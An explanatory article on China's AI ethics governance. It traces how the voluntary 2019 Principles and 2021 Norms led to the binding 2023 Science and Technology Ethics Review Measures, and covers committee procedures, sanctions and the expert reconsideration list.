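# China's AI ethics governance: from the 2019 principles to the 2023 ethics review

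## What the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms asked for

China's AI ethics governance consists of the principles, norms and review procedures with which Chinese authorities try to keep AI research and use within ethical limits. The first national texts, both voluntary, were the Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence (the 2019 Principles), published on 17 June 2019, and the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the 2021 Norms), published on 25 September 2021. Since 1 December 2023, the binding Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (the 2023 Measures) have required institutions such as universities, companies and hospitals to submit certain AI projects to an internal ethics committee for review. The same group of experts issued both voluntary texts, which stem from an industrial development plan.

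### The 2017 plan and the expert committee

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which is mostly about growth. In DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), the main target is for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also called for initial ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, an initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025, and a more comprehensive system by 2030.

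The plan lists ethics among its "guarantee measures", next to tax incentives and technical standards, under a heading about laws and norms "that promote the development of AI". It calls for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing decisions and holding people to account, and a code of conduct for designers of AI products. A passage on supervision also calls for tougher discipline against data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct. Neither the 2019 principles nor the 2021 norms provide for such discipline.

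The plan's implementation office is part of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST, 科技部), which helps to explain why a science ministry took the lead on AI ethics. According to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, the office brought together 15 ministries and commissions and started work in November 2017. In early 2019 it created the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, hereafter the Governance Expert Committee). Liu's report for the state broadcaster CGTN, *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), dates this to February, while New America's *Translation* (2019) gives March, citing the committee's chair.

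That chair was Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University. New America lists six other members: Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii, a facial recognition company. Two of the seven came from firms that the principles would address, and none came from a consumer or civil-society organisation. The committee's brief was to work out policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation, not to supervise companies.

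The committee made the principles its main task for the year. Its Chinese announcement, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), describes an online call for suggestions, repeated discussion among experts and a wider consultation. At the end of May 2019, a Beijing research academy published its own AI principles, and an industry alliance released a draft pledge of self-discipline. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), from the Berlin institute MERICS, called the committee's text the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to then.

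### The eight principles of 2019

Each of the 2019 Principles is a short paragraph addressed to everyone involved in developing AI. Two of them, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders as "harmony and friendliness" and "inclusivity and sharing", set out what AI is for. It should serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values, respect human rights and safeguard "societal security". It should also save resources, narrow the gaps between regions and help disadvantaged groups adapt, and nobody should use it to build data or platform monopolies.

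The principles on fairness and privacy protect individuals. Under these principles, developers should eliminate bias and discrimination at every stage, from acquiring data to designing the algorithm to applying the product. People have the right to know and to choose, and should be able to revoke permission to use their data.

Under the principle headed "secure/safe and controllable", AI systems should "continuously improve" their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and "gradually achieve" auditability and traceability. A company whose system nobody can audit today is therefore still in line with the principle if it is working on the problem. The text doesn't define controllability or set a date by which a system should have it. Under "shared responsibility", somebody should establish an accountability mechanism that clarifies the responsibilities of developers,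 users and beneficiaries, but the principle doesn't assign those responsibilities itself.

"Open collaboration" and "agile governance" are about how to govern AI. Open collaboration means working across disciplines and borders towards an international framework, while respecting each country's own practice. Agile governance means finding and resolving risks as they arise, without holding up innovation. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, a comparison of several countries' guidelines, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) thought this might be a new idea. They explained that a law can take so long to pass in China that the technology has changed by then. The same principle also calls for continued research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", but doesn't name any.

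The committee expected to bring the principles into laboratories mostly through education and persuasion, judging by what its members said in China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019). Zeng Yi said that many AI engineers have no training in judging the long-term social effects of their work, and that teaching developers and the public was the key to putting the principles into practice. Li Renhan wanted experts, legislators and entrepreneurs to work together to write timely rules that left room for growth.

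### What the 2021 Norms added

The committee published the 2021 Norms at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference in Beijing. Their stated purpose was to refine and implement the 2019 Principles. In an interview on a Tsinghua University page (*薛澜*), Xue Lan explained that if nobody deals with the small problems of a new technology, they can pile up until society turns against it. The Norms were meant to give companies a clear standard to follow and government departments one they could use.

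The 2021 norms begin with six basic requirements for everybody: enhance human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure controllability and trustworthiness, strengthen accountability, and improve ethical literacy. Eighteen specific requirements follow, grouped by type of activity.

| Activity | What it covers | Articles | What the Norms ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
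| Management | Strategy, laws and standards, allocation of resources, supervision | 5–9 | Agile governance, leading by example, proper use of power, risk monitoring and early warning, openness to all stakeholders |
| Research and development | Science, technology and product development | 10–13 | Self-discipline, better data, safety and transparency, ethics review against bias |
| Supply | Production, operation and sale | 14–17 | Fair competition, quality control, notice to users and a way to opt out, emergency plans |
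| Use | Purchase, consumption and operation | 18–22 | Evaluation before use, no misuse, no illegal use, reporting of flaws, learning the necessary skills |

The Norms took effect on publication under article 25, although the archive entry with the full English text, AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), misleadingly labels them as only a proposal. Taking effect meant little, however, because the Norms came from an expert committee and created no legal duty of their own.

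The wording on control changed most. The 2019 principles treated controllability as a quality that engineers should keep improving. The 2021 norms made it a set of rights for people, who may choose whether to accept an AI service, withdraw from an interaction at any time, and suspend the system's operation at any time. AGORA's English version has "suspend", while CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) has "terminate". The Chinese text on the ministry's own site, 科技部's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), uses 中止, which means "suspend". AGORA's version also refers to "meaningful" human control, an adjective with no counterpart in the Chinese. A more important problem than either discrepancy is that the article grants the right to suspend to humans in general, and the Norms do not indicate which people may stop which systems. A bank's customer, for example, can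 reasonably stop using its chatbot but can hardly switch off its fraud detection.

The 2019 principles called for clarifying who is responsible for what. The 2021 norms added that humans are always ultimately responsible, so a company cannot blame a harmful decision on its model. The norms leave open which person in the company must answer for it.

The requirements for suppliers come closest to being checkable by an outsider. Under article 16, a company should tell users clearly that a product contains AI, state what the product can and cannot do, and offer a simple way to leave the AI mode. Under article 17, it should monitor its systems, respond to feedback, and prepare to handle emergencies and compensate losses. The 2019 Principles had asked only for notice of possible risks.

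Article 13, which matters most for what came later, asks developers to "strengthen ethics review" while they collect data and develop algorithms, in order to avoid bias. It came two years before the 2023 Measures turned ethics review of AI into a procedure, and it does not specify who reviews, when, or by what standard. Article 10 asks developers to examine their own work, which suggests that they were to do the review themselves (AGORA translates this as "self-censorship", which is misleading). There was little existing review to strengthen, even in health care, which already had ethics committees. MERICS had found that most medical AI escaped these committees because technology firms rather than health care companies developed it. In several provinces and cities, the committees also lacked technical knowledge of AI.

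The 2021 norms dropped the 2019 principles' reference to more advanced future AI. Article 8 of the norms calls for managers to study and monitor potential risks and set up early warning, which is more practical than anything in the 2019 principles.

### A biased dataset under both texts

Suppose a lender is training a model to screen loan applications. Its engineers find that the lender's old records contain few rural borrowers, and that the model rejects rural applicants who would have repaid.

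Under the 2019 Principles, the lender should eliminate the bias in both the data and the algorithm. It should also work towards a system that others can audit and trace, and warn applicants of possible risks, but the Principles give no further guidance.

The 2021 Norms give the engineers more to do. Article 11 calls for complete and accurate data, so they should look for the missing records. Article 13 calls for a stronger ethics review that considers the needs of different groups. If the lender sells the model to other banks, article 15 bars it from selling a product below the quality standards, and article 16 requires it to state the model's limits. Vulnerable groups should have an alternative if they need one, such as a loan officer in this case. The banks that buy the model also have a duty to evaluate it before use and report any flaws they find.

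A conscientious lender would still have to decide whether fairness means approving rural and urban applicants at the same rate or making mistakes about them at the same rate. The two can conflict, and the Norms offer no measure. They also don't specify who should sit on the review, whether training must stop in the meantime, what record to keep, or who can overrule a product manager who wants to launch. The lender doesn't have to report to any authority, and neither text provides for any consequence if it carries on regardless. According to CSET's introduction to its translation, the Norms specify no means of enforcement and no punishments. Legal risk could come only from other sources, such as the data laws that developers are told to obey in article 11.

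### Criticism at the time

The assessments below date from 2019 to 2021, when China had no general duty of ethics review for AI. Eleven days after the 2019 Principles appeared, Daly and colleagues wrote that the Chinese initiatives lacked legal enforceability, like AI ethics guidelines elsewhere. The principles that the G20 countries agreed in the same month were not binding either.

MERICS argued that the gap between principle and practice, wide in many countries, was especially wide in China because the Communist Party regards AI as a tool of government and ranks political security above individual rights. Companies therefore face conflicting incentives, because the state urges them to be ethical but is also a major customer for surveillance technology. The report estimated that one million or more Muslims were held in detention camps in Xinjiang, where AI played a large part in the repression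 of Uighurs and other minorities. It named Megvii among the firms linked to software for tracking minorities. Megvii had an executive on the Governance Expert Committee and had set up an internal ethics committee, but one of that committee's listed members said he had never joined.

MERICS stopped short of calling this hypocrisy. In its reading, China's leaders see no contradiction because they consider stability the highest collective good, and the phrases "human rights" and "societal security" in the 2019 Principles reflect that view. If so, better enforcement would not have answered the objection, because even strictly enforced principles could have left police surveillance unrestricted.

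Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, agreed on the facts but were much more sympathetic. They noted that the privacy principle binds companies while the state keeps full access to personal data, and attributed public acceptance of this to a Confucian tradition of trust in government. They argued that the Chinese principles steer developers towards the good of society, whereas the European Union's set limits that protect individuals. Part of their evidence is weak, because they contrasted a European "must" with a Chinese wish to remove discrimination "as much as possible", a qualifier that appears in an English version the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) reposted from China Daily but not in the Chinese original. Their other example, that transparency should "continuously improve", matches the original. Their comparison also used only the 2019 Chinese text.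 Article 7 of the 2021 Norms forbids the improper use of power in managing AI where it infringes people's privacy, freedom or dignity, which on paper covers officials. The article does not define improper use or specify where a citizen could complain.

Kaushik (2021), in *AI Ethics*, mainly criticised the Norms as vague, loosely drafted and full of ideals that are easy to prescribe but hard to practise. Some of the oddities came from a poor translation. For example, Kaushik quoted a rule that managers should "rush for quick success", but the original Chinese rule forbids it. The Norms are hard to put into practice whatever the translation, as the lender's case shows.

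In June 2020 Xue Lan, the committee's head, said that more AI companies had published internal policies based on the 2019 Principles, though they should still collect less user data (Dou, 2020, *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*). Xue gave no figures and was judging the committee's own work. A year later MERICS found that few companies had turned their commitments into concrete procedures. Both can be true, because it is much easier to write a policy document than to put a procedure in place.

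A better reply is in article 24 of the Norms, which invites government departments, companies, universities, research institutes and associations to write more specific norms and measures of their own, according to their needs. On this view, the committee expected the lender or its industry association, rather than the 25 articles, to settle the lender's questions. This partly answers the charge of vagueness, but it does little about enforcement. The article only says that institutions "may" write such rules, so a company that wrote none did not breach it.

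The Chinese researchers 刘, 杨 and 高 (2021) had already concluded that ethics would need support from law. Their study of what ethical supervision of AI in China would require, *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, called for a framework combining ethics, law and policy, and for ethics oversight bodies at several levels. The party and government leadership took up ethics oversight in March 2022, six months after the Norms, in a document that covered all of science and technology.

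## How ethics review became an official duty

The duty to submit AI projects for ethics review comes largely from medicine and the life sciences. Chinese hospitals began forming ethics committees in the 1990s, and a 2016 health ministry rule required them to review biomedical research on humans. After a scandal in 2018, China's leaders extended this model to all of science and technology, including AI.

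### The gene-editing case and the national commission

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. He had presented an ethics approval in the name of a private Shenzhen hospital, but the hospital denied giving it. Investigators concluded that he had forged the ethics papers, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Caixin's *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023) opens its account of the new review rules with this case.

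China already had a rule against what He Jiankui did. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* (Xue and Shang, 2022) recounts that the health ministry had long forbidden the genetic modification of human embryos for reproduction. It also notes that the 2003 guidelines on embryonic stem cells repeated Western principles without explaining how to carry them out, much as critics later complained about the AI norms. The He case also showed that a researcher could go ahead by relying on a document that nobody outside the project had checked.

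In July 2019 a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission (国家科技伦理委员会). The ethics commission, which is separate from the Governance Expert Committee, was to coordinate the government bodies responsible for ethics in every science. It has three subcommittees, for AI, life sciences and medicine. Some accounts date its founding to 2019 and others to 2020. The later date probably refers to the start of its work, because *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, by the law firm Han Kun (2023), counts the founding plan among the policy documents issued since 2019.

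### The 2021 revision of the science law

The revised Law on Progress of Science and Technology, in force since 1 January 2022, made ethics review a legal duty. China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021) gives the legislature's English version. The law's provisions on ethics review cover all fields and do not mention AI.

| Article | What it provides |
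|---|---|
| 98 | The state improves its system for governing the ethics of science |
| 103 | The state sets up an ethics committee; research institutions, universities, companies and public institutions must set up a review mechanism under state rules and carry out reviews |
| 107 | Research and applications that violate scientific ethics are prohibited; serious breaches of management rules go into a database of research dishonesty |
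| 112 | Sanctions for work that violates scientific ethics |
| 113 | Sanctions for activities that breach management rules |
| 115 | Penalties in other laws apply where this law has none; violators may also face civil or criminal liability |

Article 103 is the legal basis for the rules that followed. It makes the institution that does the research responsible for ethics review and leaves the details to other state rules, which did not yet exist for most of AI.

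### The 2022 Opinions

The party and government leadership outlined those rules in the CCP Central Committee and State Council General Offices' *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), published on 20 March 2022. A draft, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), had appeared two months before the 2021 Norms. The Opinions are a policy document, but lower bodies had to act on them because the offices that issued them pass on the leadership's decisions. In October 2022, for example, the Party group of the Chinese Academy of Sciences issued implementing opinions for all the academy's institutes.

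The Opinions contain five ethical principles:

- advance human well-being
- respect the right to life
- uphold fairness and justice
- control risks reasonably
- maintain openness and transparency

The principle on the right to life covers physical and mental health, dignity, privacy and the right of participants to know and choose. It also calls for using fewer laboratory animals, which shows how heavily the list draws on biomedical research. None of the five principles includes the 2021 Norms' requirement that people be able to suspend an AI system.

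Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies bear the main responsibility. They must find and deal with the ethical risks in their own work. Organisations in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI must also set up an ethics committee if their research touches "sensitive" areas. The English translation of the Opinions joins the two conditions, field and sensitivity, with "or", which would oblige every AI company to have a committee, but the 2023 Measures require both conditions in Chinese and in English. Neither document defines a sensitive area, and Han Kun regretted that this left companies unable to tell whether the duty applied to them.

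The Opinions required a committee's approval only for work involving humans or laboratory animals. Other projects needed "an ethical risk assessment or review", so a company developing an algorithm could have done only an assessment. The 2023 Measures closed much of this gap by requiring review of projects that use personal data, and of projects that may pose ethical risks to public order or sustainable development even if no human takes part.

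The Opinions also instructed the national commission to draw up a list of activities with high ethical risk. Institutions would have to register these activities, and outside experts would check the results of their ethics reviews. This second check responds more directly to the He case than the five principles do, because the researcher's institution does not choose the experts who check its approval.

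### From the April 2023 draft to the final text

MOST released a draft of the Measures on 4 April 2023 and took comments until 3 May, according to China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China* (2023). The law and the Opinions had already named companies, although China Briefing presented their inclusion in the draft as new. Including companies did set the draft apart from the *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023), review rules for life science and medical research that the health commission and three other bodies had issued in February. Han Kun explained in a note on the draft that those rules make hospitals, universities and research institutes responsible for review, whereas the draft added companies, including those working on AI.

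The most important change for AI is in the standard that a committee applies to data and algorithms. In the draft, reproduced in AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), the committee was to check a project's data security and whether the research and development of its algorithms and systems was fair, impartial, transparent, reliable and controllable. The final version, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), widens this in article 15:

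- It adds models to algorithms and systems, and covers their design, implementation and application.
- It adds the protection of personal information to data security.
- It asks for a reasonable plan for assessing ethical risks and handling emergencies, and for full protection of users' rights.

The official Chinese text also requires algorithms, models and systems to meet "relevant state requirements", a phrase missing from the English translation. A committee must therefore check an AI project against the state's other rules as well as ethical principles.

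The change from development to application in the final text means that a committee must also consider how a system will be used. Under the draft, it could have approved a well-built face recognition model without asking where its owner meant to install it.

The drafters did not change the AI entries on the list of projects that need expert reconsideration. Both versions include developing algorithms, applications or systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness, and developing highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks. A third entry, on systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, may also involve AI.

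The final Measures also gave ministries more freedom than the draft. Under the draft, a ministry could apply its own review rules in its field only if their requirements were "not lower" than those of the Measures. In the final text, the ministry's rules need only "conform to the spirit" of the Measures. Han Kun thought this let ministries adjust the strictness of review and indirectly gave companies some leeway. The change also made it easier to write separate rules for AI, as ten departments did in 2026.

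The national commission has a smaller role than the Opinions had set out. MOST publishes the reconsideration list under article 25 and guides oversight nationwide under article 40, while the commission gives professional and academic advice on important matters. Its role shrank because a reorganisation of party and state bodies in March 2023 turned it into an expert committee under a new party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission.

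### In what sense the 2023 Measures bind

The 2023 Measures are a normative document (规范性文件), the lowest rank of Chinese legislation. Above this rank are, in descending order, laws passed by the legislature, administrative regulations issued by the State Council, and rules (规章) issued by ministries. Ministries normally issue rules by numbered order, and they send out normative documents by notice. The Measures came with notice number 167 of 2023, and the ministry's website files them under normative documents. By contrast, the ministry issued its procedure for administrative penalties, the *科学技术部行政处罚实施办法* (2023), as Order No. 20.

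Ten bodies signed the notice. Five are government ministries or commissions, including MOST and MIIT, and the others are three national academies, the China Association for Science and Technology and a committee of the Central Military Commission. According to the notice, the party's Central Science and Technology Commission had agreed to the Measures. Its approval carries great political weight because officials in every ministry answer to the party, but it does not raise the document's legal rank.

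Article 103 of the law requires institutions to set up and carry out ethics review under the relevant state rules, and the 2023 Measures supply those rules. A company that refuses to review its projects at all therefore breaks the law itself. Xue and Shang describe normative documents as having no legal effectiveness, which goes too far for the Measures. It is less clear whether a company also breaks the law by violating a detail of the Measures, for example by having six committee members instead of the required seven.

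Under the Measures, the head of a project within their scope must apply for ethics review. The institution must give its ethics committee staff and money and protect the committee's independence. It must also register the committee on a national platform and report on its work every year. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024), an analysis in a Chinese medical ethics journal, credits the Measures with clarifying who is responsible and strengthening that party's duties.

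The low rank matters most for penalties. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a normative document cannot create an administrative penalty, so the drafters could not have set a fine even if they had wanted one. Article 47 lists the violations by institutions and researchers:

- obtaining approval by fraud, or forging or altering approval documents
- starting a project on the reconsideration list without review and expert reconsideration
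- starting any other project without the required approval
- going beyond what the committee approved
- interfering with a review, which was not in the draft's list
- any other breach of the Measures

Article 48 does the same for committees and their members, who may not help an institution get approval by deception, show favouritism, abuse their power or neglect their duty. Neither article specifies penalties. The authority with jurisdiction punishes violations under other "laws, administrative regulations, and relevant provisions", and civil or criminal liability follows where there is damage or a crime.

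### What a violator can face

Suppose the lender in the earlier example, which trains a model to screen loan applications, uses its customers' records without asking any ethics committee. The project falls under the Measures because it uses personal data, so starting it without approval violates article 47. Under article 49, the company is the first to investigate violations by its own staff. If the company or its head is suspected, the case goes to the department above the company. If a private lender has no department above it, the case goes to the science department of its province.

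Han Kun pointed to article 112 of the science law as an example of the liability that could follow. The authority orders the violator to correct the fault. If the violator has received public research money or made illegal gains, the authority also stops the project, takes back the money and confiscates the gains. In serious cases it makes the violation public and bars the violator for a time from publicly funded projects and from applying for research permits. The managers responsible can be punished too. According to the Chinese text that Han Kun quotes, the researchers' own employer may also order the correction. CSET's translation includes this option, but the legislature's English version omits it.

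However, article 112 applies to work that is itself unethical, and the lender's model may turn out to be fair. Article 113 seems to fit a skipped review alone better, since it covers breaches of the management rules for scientific activities, though it does not specify whether the Measures are among those rules. It provides for an order to correct the breach within a time limit and a warning or public reprimand. Most of its other sanctions concern public research money, which the lender does not use. Neither article sets the amount of a fine for an ethics violation.

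The Opinions, issued by the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council, added sanctions for individuals. A person responsible for a violation can lose research funding, honours and professional certificates, and a party member also faces party discipline. These sanctions are serious for a professor at a public university, whose career depends on state grants and official standing, but matter much less to an engineer at a private company that pays for its own research.

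Criminal law also treats the two fields differently. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited human embryo has been a crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison, but there is no comparable offence of developing AI without an ethics review. The lender's greatest financial risk comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, which sets fines for serious violations of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. The lender could be fined for misusing its customers' data even with a committee's approval.

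## How to carry out a review under the 2023 Measures

Under article 9 of the 2023 Measures, people who want to carry out any scientific or technical activity must first assess its ethical risks, using a method that their institution's ethics committee has written. If the assessment puts the project within the scope of article 2, the project leader must apply to the committee for a review. 周, 孙 and 周 warn that such risks are hard to quantify and that few methods exist. The nearest model they could suggest was a 2023 guideline for weighing the benefits and risks of new drugs.

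### Whether the project needs a review

Article 2 covers four kinds of activity:

- those that test, survey or observe people, or use human biological samples or personal information
- those that use laboratory animals
- those that do neither directly but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development
- those for which other laws, regulations or state rules require an ethics review

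Most AI projects fall under the first item because training data often contain personal information. A model that uses temperature logs to predict which of a company's servers will overheat probably falls outside all four items, so its developers can stop after the risk assessment.

The fourth item brings in China's internet rules. Zhong Lun's *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, a law firm's guide to the Measures, points to the rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered text, images and sound). Both require providers to have an ethics review system. It is debatable whether this means they must review each model, but a recommendation service normally uses its readers' histories, which puts it in scope anyway.

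Article 53 lets provinces write their own detailed rules. The science bureau of Chongqing, a municipality with the rank of a province, did so in *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), a guide in force since 1 February 2025. The guide adds a fifth kind of activity, the management, development, supply and use of AI. Those four terms are the headings of the voluntary 2021 Norms, which the guide cites. Read literally, the addition would require a company that only buys a chatbot to hold an ethics review. That reading seems unlikely to prevail because the document offers only general guidance, but an AI developer in Chongqing would struggle to argue that a project needs no review.

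### Which committee reviews it

Article 4 requires an AI company to have its own ethics committee if its research is ethically sensitive. The term is undefined, and law firms disagree about which companies it covers. Zhong Lun tells companies in life sciences, medicine and AI that they must have a committee. Han Kun thinks only companies with sensitive research and a considerable need for review, such as drug developers, must have one, and that others may choose. The article's wording supports Han Kun's reading. An AI company may want a committee anyway, because Zhong Lun describes a working one as an important criterion when companies file their algorithms with the authorities.

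The alternative, under article 13, is to commission another institution's committee in writing. The official Chinese text allows this when the institution's own committee is not capable of doing the review, when the institution has no committee, or when the researcher belongs to no institution. The English translation merges the last two cases and leaves out independent researchers. According to 周, 孙 and 周, these researchers previously had to attach themselves to an institution, and nobody has yet worked out how to check the quality of their work or carry out follow-up reviews.

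Commissioning an outside review is the obvious choice for a small firm with one project a year. A company that constantly develops models would probably find it slow and would have to show trade secrets to outsiders, though article 8 binds committee members to confidentiality. Institutions that work together can agree to recognise one another's reviews (article 21). An international project must pass the review that each partner's country requires (article 12).

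A committee has at least seven members, including a chair. Members serve terms of up to five years and can be reappointed. Article 7 requires experts in the relevant science or technology, experts in fields such as ethics and law, members of different sexes, and members from outside the institution. It sets no minimum share of outsiders, so a company's own employees can form the majority.

### The application file

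The project leader submits six sets of documents under article 9:

1. an overview of the project, with its purpose, its necessity and any earlier ethics reviews
2. the project plan, with the possible ethical risks, the measures against them, an emergency plan and the form in which the results will appear
3. the credentials of the institutions involved, the team's experience and ethics training, the source of funding and a declaration of conflicts of interest
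4. consent forms, and an account of where data, samples or animals come from
5. a signed commitment to research ethics and integrity
6. anything else the committee asks for

Chongqing's sample application form covers much less. It has nine entries, including the project's purpose, scientific basis, risks and value, but none for the data's source or an emergency plan. An applicant who filled in only the form would leave out much of what article 9 requires.

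The committee then decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. If documents are missing, it must name them all at once (article 10). The 30-day limit for a decision runs from acceptance, and the Measures set no deadline for acceptance, so the decision may come more than 30 days after the applicant submits the file.

### What the committee checks

If a private company wants to develop a model that chooses news for each reader of its app, its committee must check under article 15(5) that the company handles data lawfully and that the model is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable in design and in use.

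The company needs a sound plan for monitoring data risks and handling emergencies. The committee might ask whether readers agreed to this use of their reading histories, how long the company keeps the histories, and who would notice a leak.

For the news model, fairness could mean that readers in small towns see flood warnings as soon as readers in cities do. Transparency could mean that a reader can find out why a story is at the top. Controllability could mean that an editor can remove a false story from every feed within minutes.

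The rest of article 15 also requires the project to have scientific and social value, a reasonable balance of risks and benefits, and qualified staff. If the company recruits readers for a trial, the committee also checks how it obtains their consent. None of these criteria has a numerical threshold, so the committee has to decide for itself how much later a flood warning may reach a small town, just as the lender's engineers had to choose their own measure of fairness under the 2021 Norms.

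### The meeting, the vote and the decision

The full procedure requires a meeting, in person or by video. At least five members must attend, and they must include the different categories of member listed in article 7, so a company cannot meet the requirement with five of its engineers. The committee can question the applicant and invite outside advisers, who have no vote.

A decision needs the support of at least two-thirds of the members present, which means four votes when five or six attend. The rule is looser than the one for medical research, which requires more than half of all members. In a committee of 15, a medical project needs eight votes, but four could approve the news model if only five members attended. 周, 孙 and 周 explain the looser rule as a concession to the needs of non-medical institutions, especially small ones and those with new committees.

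Article 16 allows four decisions:

- approval
- approval after changes
- another review after changes
- refusal

The committee must specify the changes it wants or give reasons for a refusal. Every decision needs a two-thirds majority, so a three-to-two vote is not enough. The Measures have no rule for deadlocks, so a committee would do well to include one in its charter. Chongqing's sample ballot has boxes for approval, approval after necessary changes and refusal, but not for another review after changes, which the guide lists as a possible decision. A member who wants to see the project again would have to write this under "other opinions".

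The committee normally decides within 30 calendar days of accepting the application. It can extend this period in special circumstances if it states the new limit. An applicant who disagrees with the decision can appeal in writing, with reasons and evidence, but only to the same committee (article 18). The Measures set no deadline for the appeal.

After approving a project, the committee normally carries out a follow-up review at least every 12 months, and can suspend or stop the project. Between these reviews, the project leader must report any change in the plan or in outside circumstances that may alter the risks.

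### Simplified and emergency reviews

A committee may use a simplified procedure when the risk is minimal, when the applicant wants a small change to an approved plan that does not affect the balance of risks and benefits, or when a follow-up review concerns a project without major changes. Article 52 defines minimal risk as the ordinary risk of daily life or a health check-up, though the comparison with a check-up is little help with software.

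In a simplified review, the chair appoints two or more members, who can approve the project but not refuse it. They record why they used the simplified procedure. The project moves to the full procedure if they reach a negative opinion, have doubts about the content or disagree, or if one of them asks for a meeting. The 30-day limit appears in the rules for the full procedure, and the committee writes its own working rules for simplified reviews.

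The emergency procedure is for situations such as epidemics and disasters, and normally takes no more than 72 hours. A hospital might use it when adapting a model that decides which patients to treat first during an outbreak. A delayed product launch would probably not qualify. Committee members with relevant expertise must take part, or outside advisers if the committee has none. Any expert reconsideration must be completed within the same 72 hours. Article 39 forbids using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

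### The reconsideration list

Some projects need a second review, by experts whom a government department convenes. The list annexed to the Measures has seven items:

1. synthesis of new species with a major impact on human life and health, values or the environment
2. research that introduces human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and grows them into individuals in an animal's womb
3. basic research that changes the genetic material of human reproductive cells, fertilised eggs or embryos before implantation
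4. clinical research on invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness
5. development of systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
6. development of algorithm models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and steer social awareness
7. development of highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks

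周, 孙 and 周 explain that the drafters considered the likelihood, type, possible spread and severity of harm when choosing the items. The last three items concern AI, and the 2026 AI Measures keep them unchanged, as MIIT's explanation in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) shows.

Item 5 most clearly fits devices that join a person's body to a computer, such as a headset that reads brain signals and adjusts the wearer's mood. Invasive implants for patients already come under item 4. A companion chatbot can also affect emotions strongly, but it fits item 5 only if the committee reads "merges" broadly enough to include a conversation between a human and a machine.

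The Measures do not define the capacity to mobilise opinion in item 6. The internet regulator defines a similar phrase, "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", and 王 and 杨 quote that definition in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)* when advising companies on filing. It includes forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can move people to a particular activity. 王 and 杨 recommend a broad reading, under which almost any service that provides information to the public may qualify. Item 6 looks narrower because it joins the capacity to mobilise opinion and the capacity to steer awareness with "and". A model that chooses news for millions of readers could not reasonably be left off the list, but a small gardening forum could be, even though it would meet the regulator's definition.

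Item 7 covers systems that are highly autonomous and pose a risk to safety or health. Software that drives a car without a human driver meets both conditions. The lender's model from the earlier example does not meet the second, even if it rejects applicants without human involvement, because a refused loan does not normally endanger safety or health. The lender therefore needs only an ordinary review. The Measures do not specify how much human supervision would take a system below "highly autonomous".

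The ethics committee decides whether a project is on the list (article 5). 周, 孙 and 周 doubt that the authorities can rely on institutions to report such projects, because researchers avoid reviews, deliberately or not, and institutions may report projects late or miss them.

### Expert reconsideration and the article 34 exemption

After the committee gives preliminary approval, the institution applies to the responsible provincial department or the national ministry for its industry, submitting the original file with the committee's opinion. The department convenes a panel of experts in the field and in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the committee that approved the project may not take part.

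The Chinese text from China's Ministry of Science and Technology requires a panel of at least five members in total, although the English translation implies five experts in the field plus the ethicists and lawyers. At least two-thirds of all members must agree, whether or not they attend, so a panel of five needs four votes and an expert's absence has the same effect as a vote against.

The panel examines the committee's opinion rather than repeating the full review. Under article 29, it considers whether the opinion complies with the law and assesses the risks fully and reasonably, given the needs of technological development and China's actual conditions. It can only agree or disagree. The department normally replies within 30 days, and the committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The Measures do not explicitly make a refusal binding on the committee, but starting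 a listed project that has not passed reconsideration is a violation under article 47.

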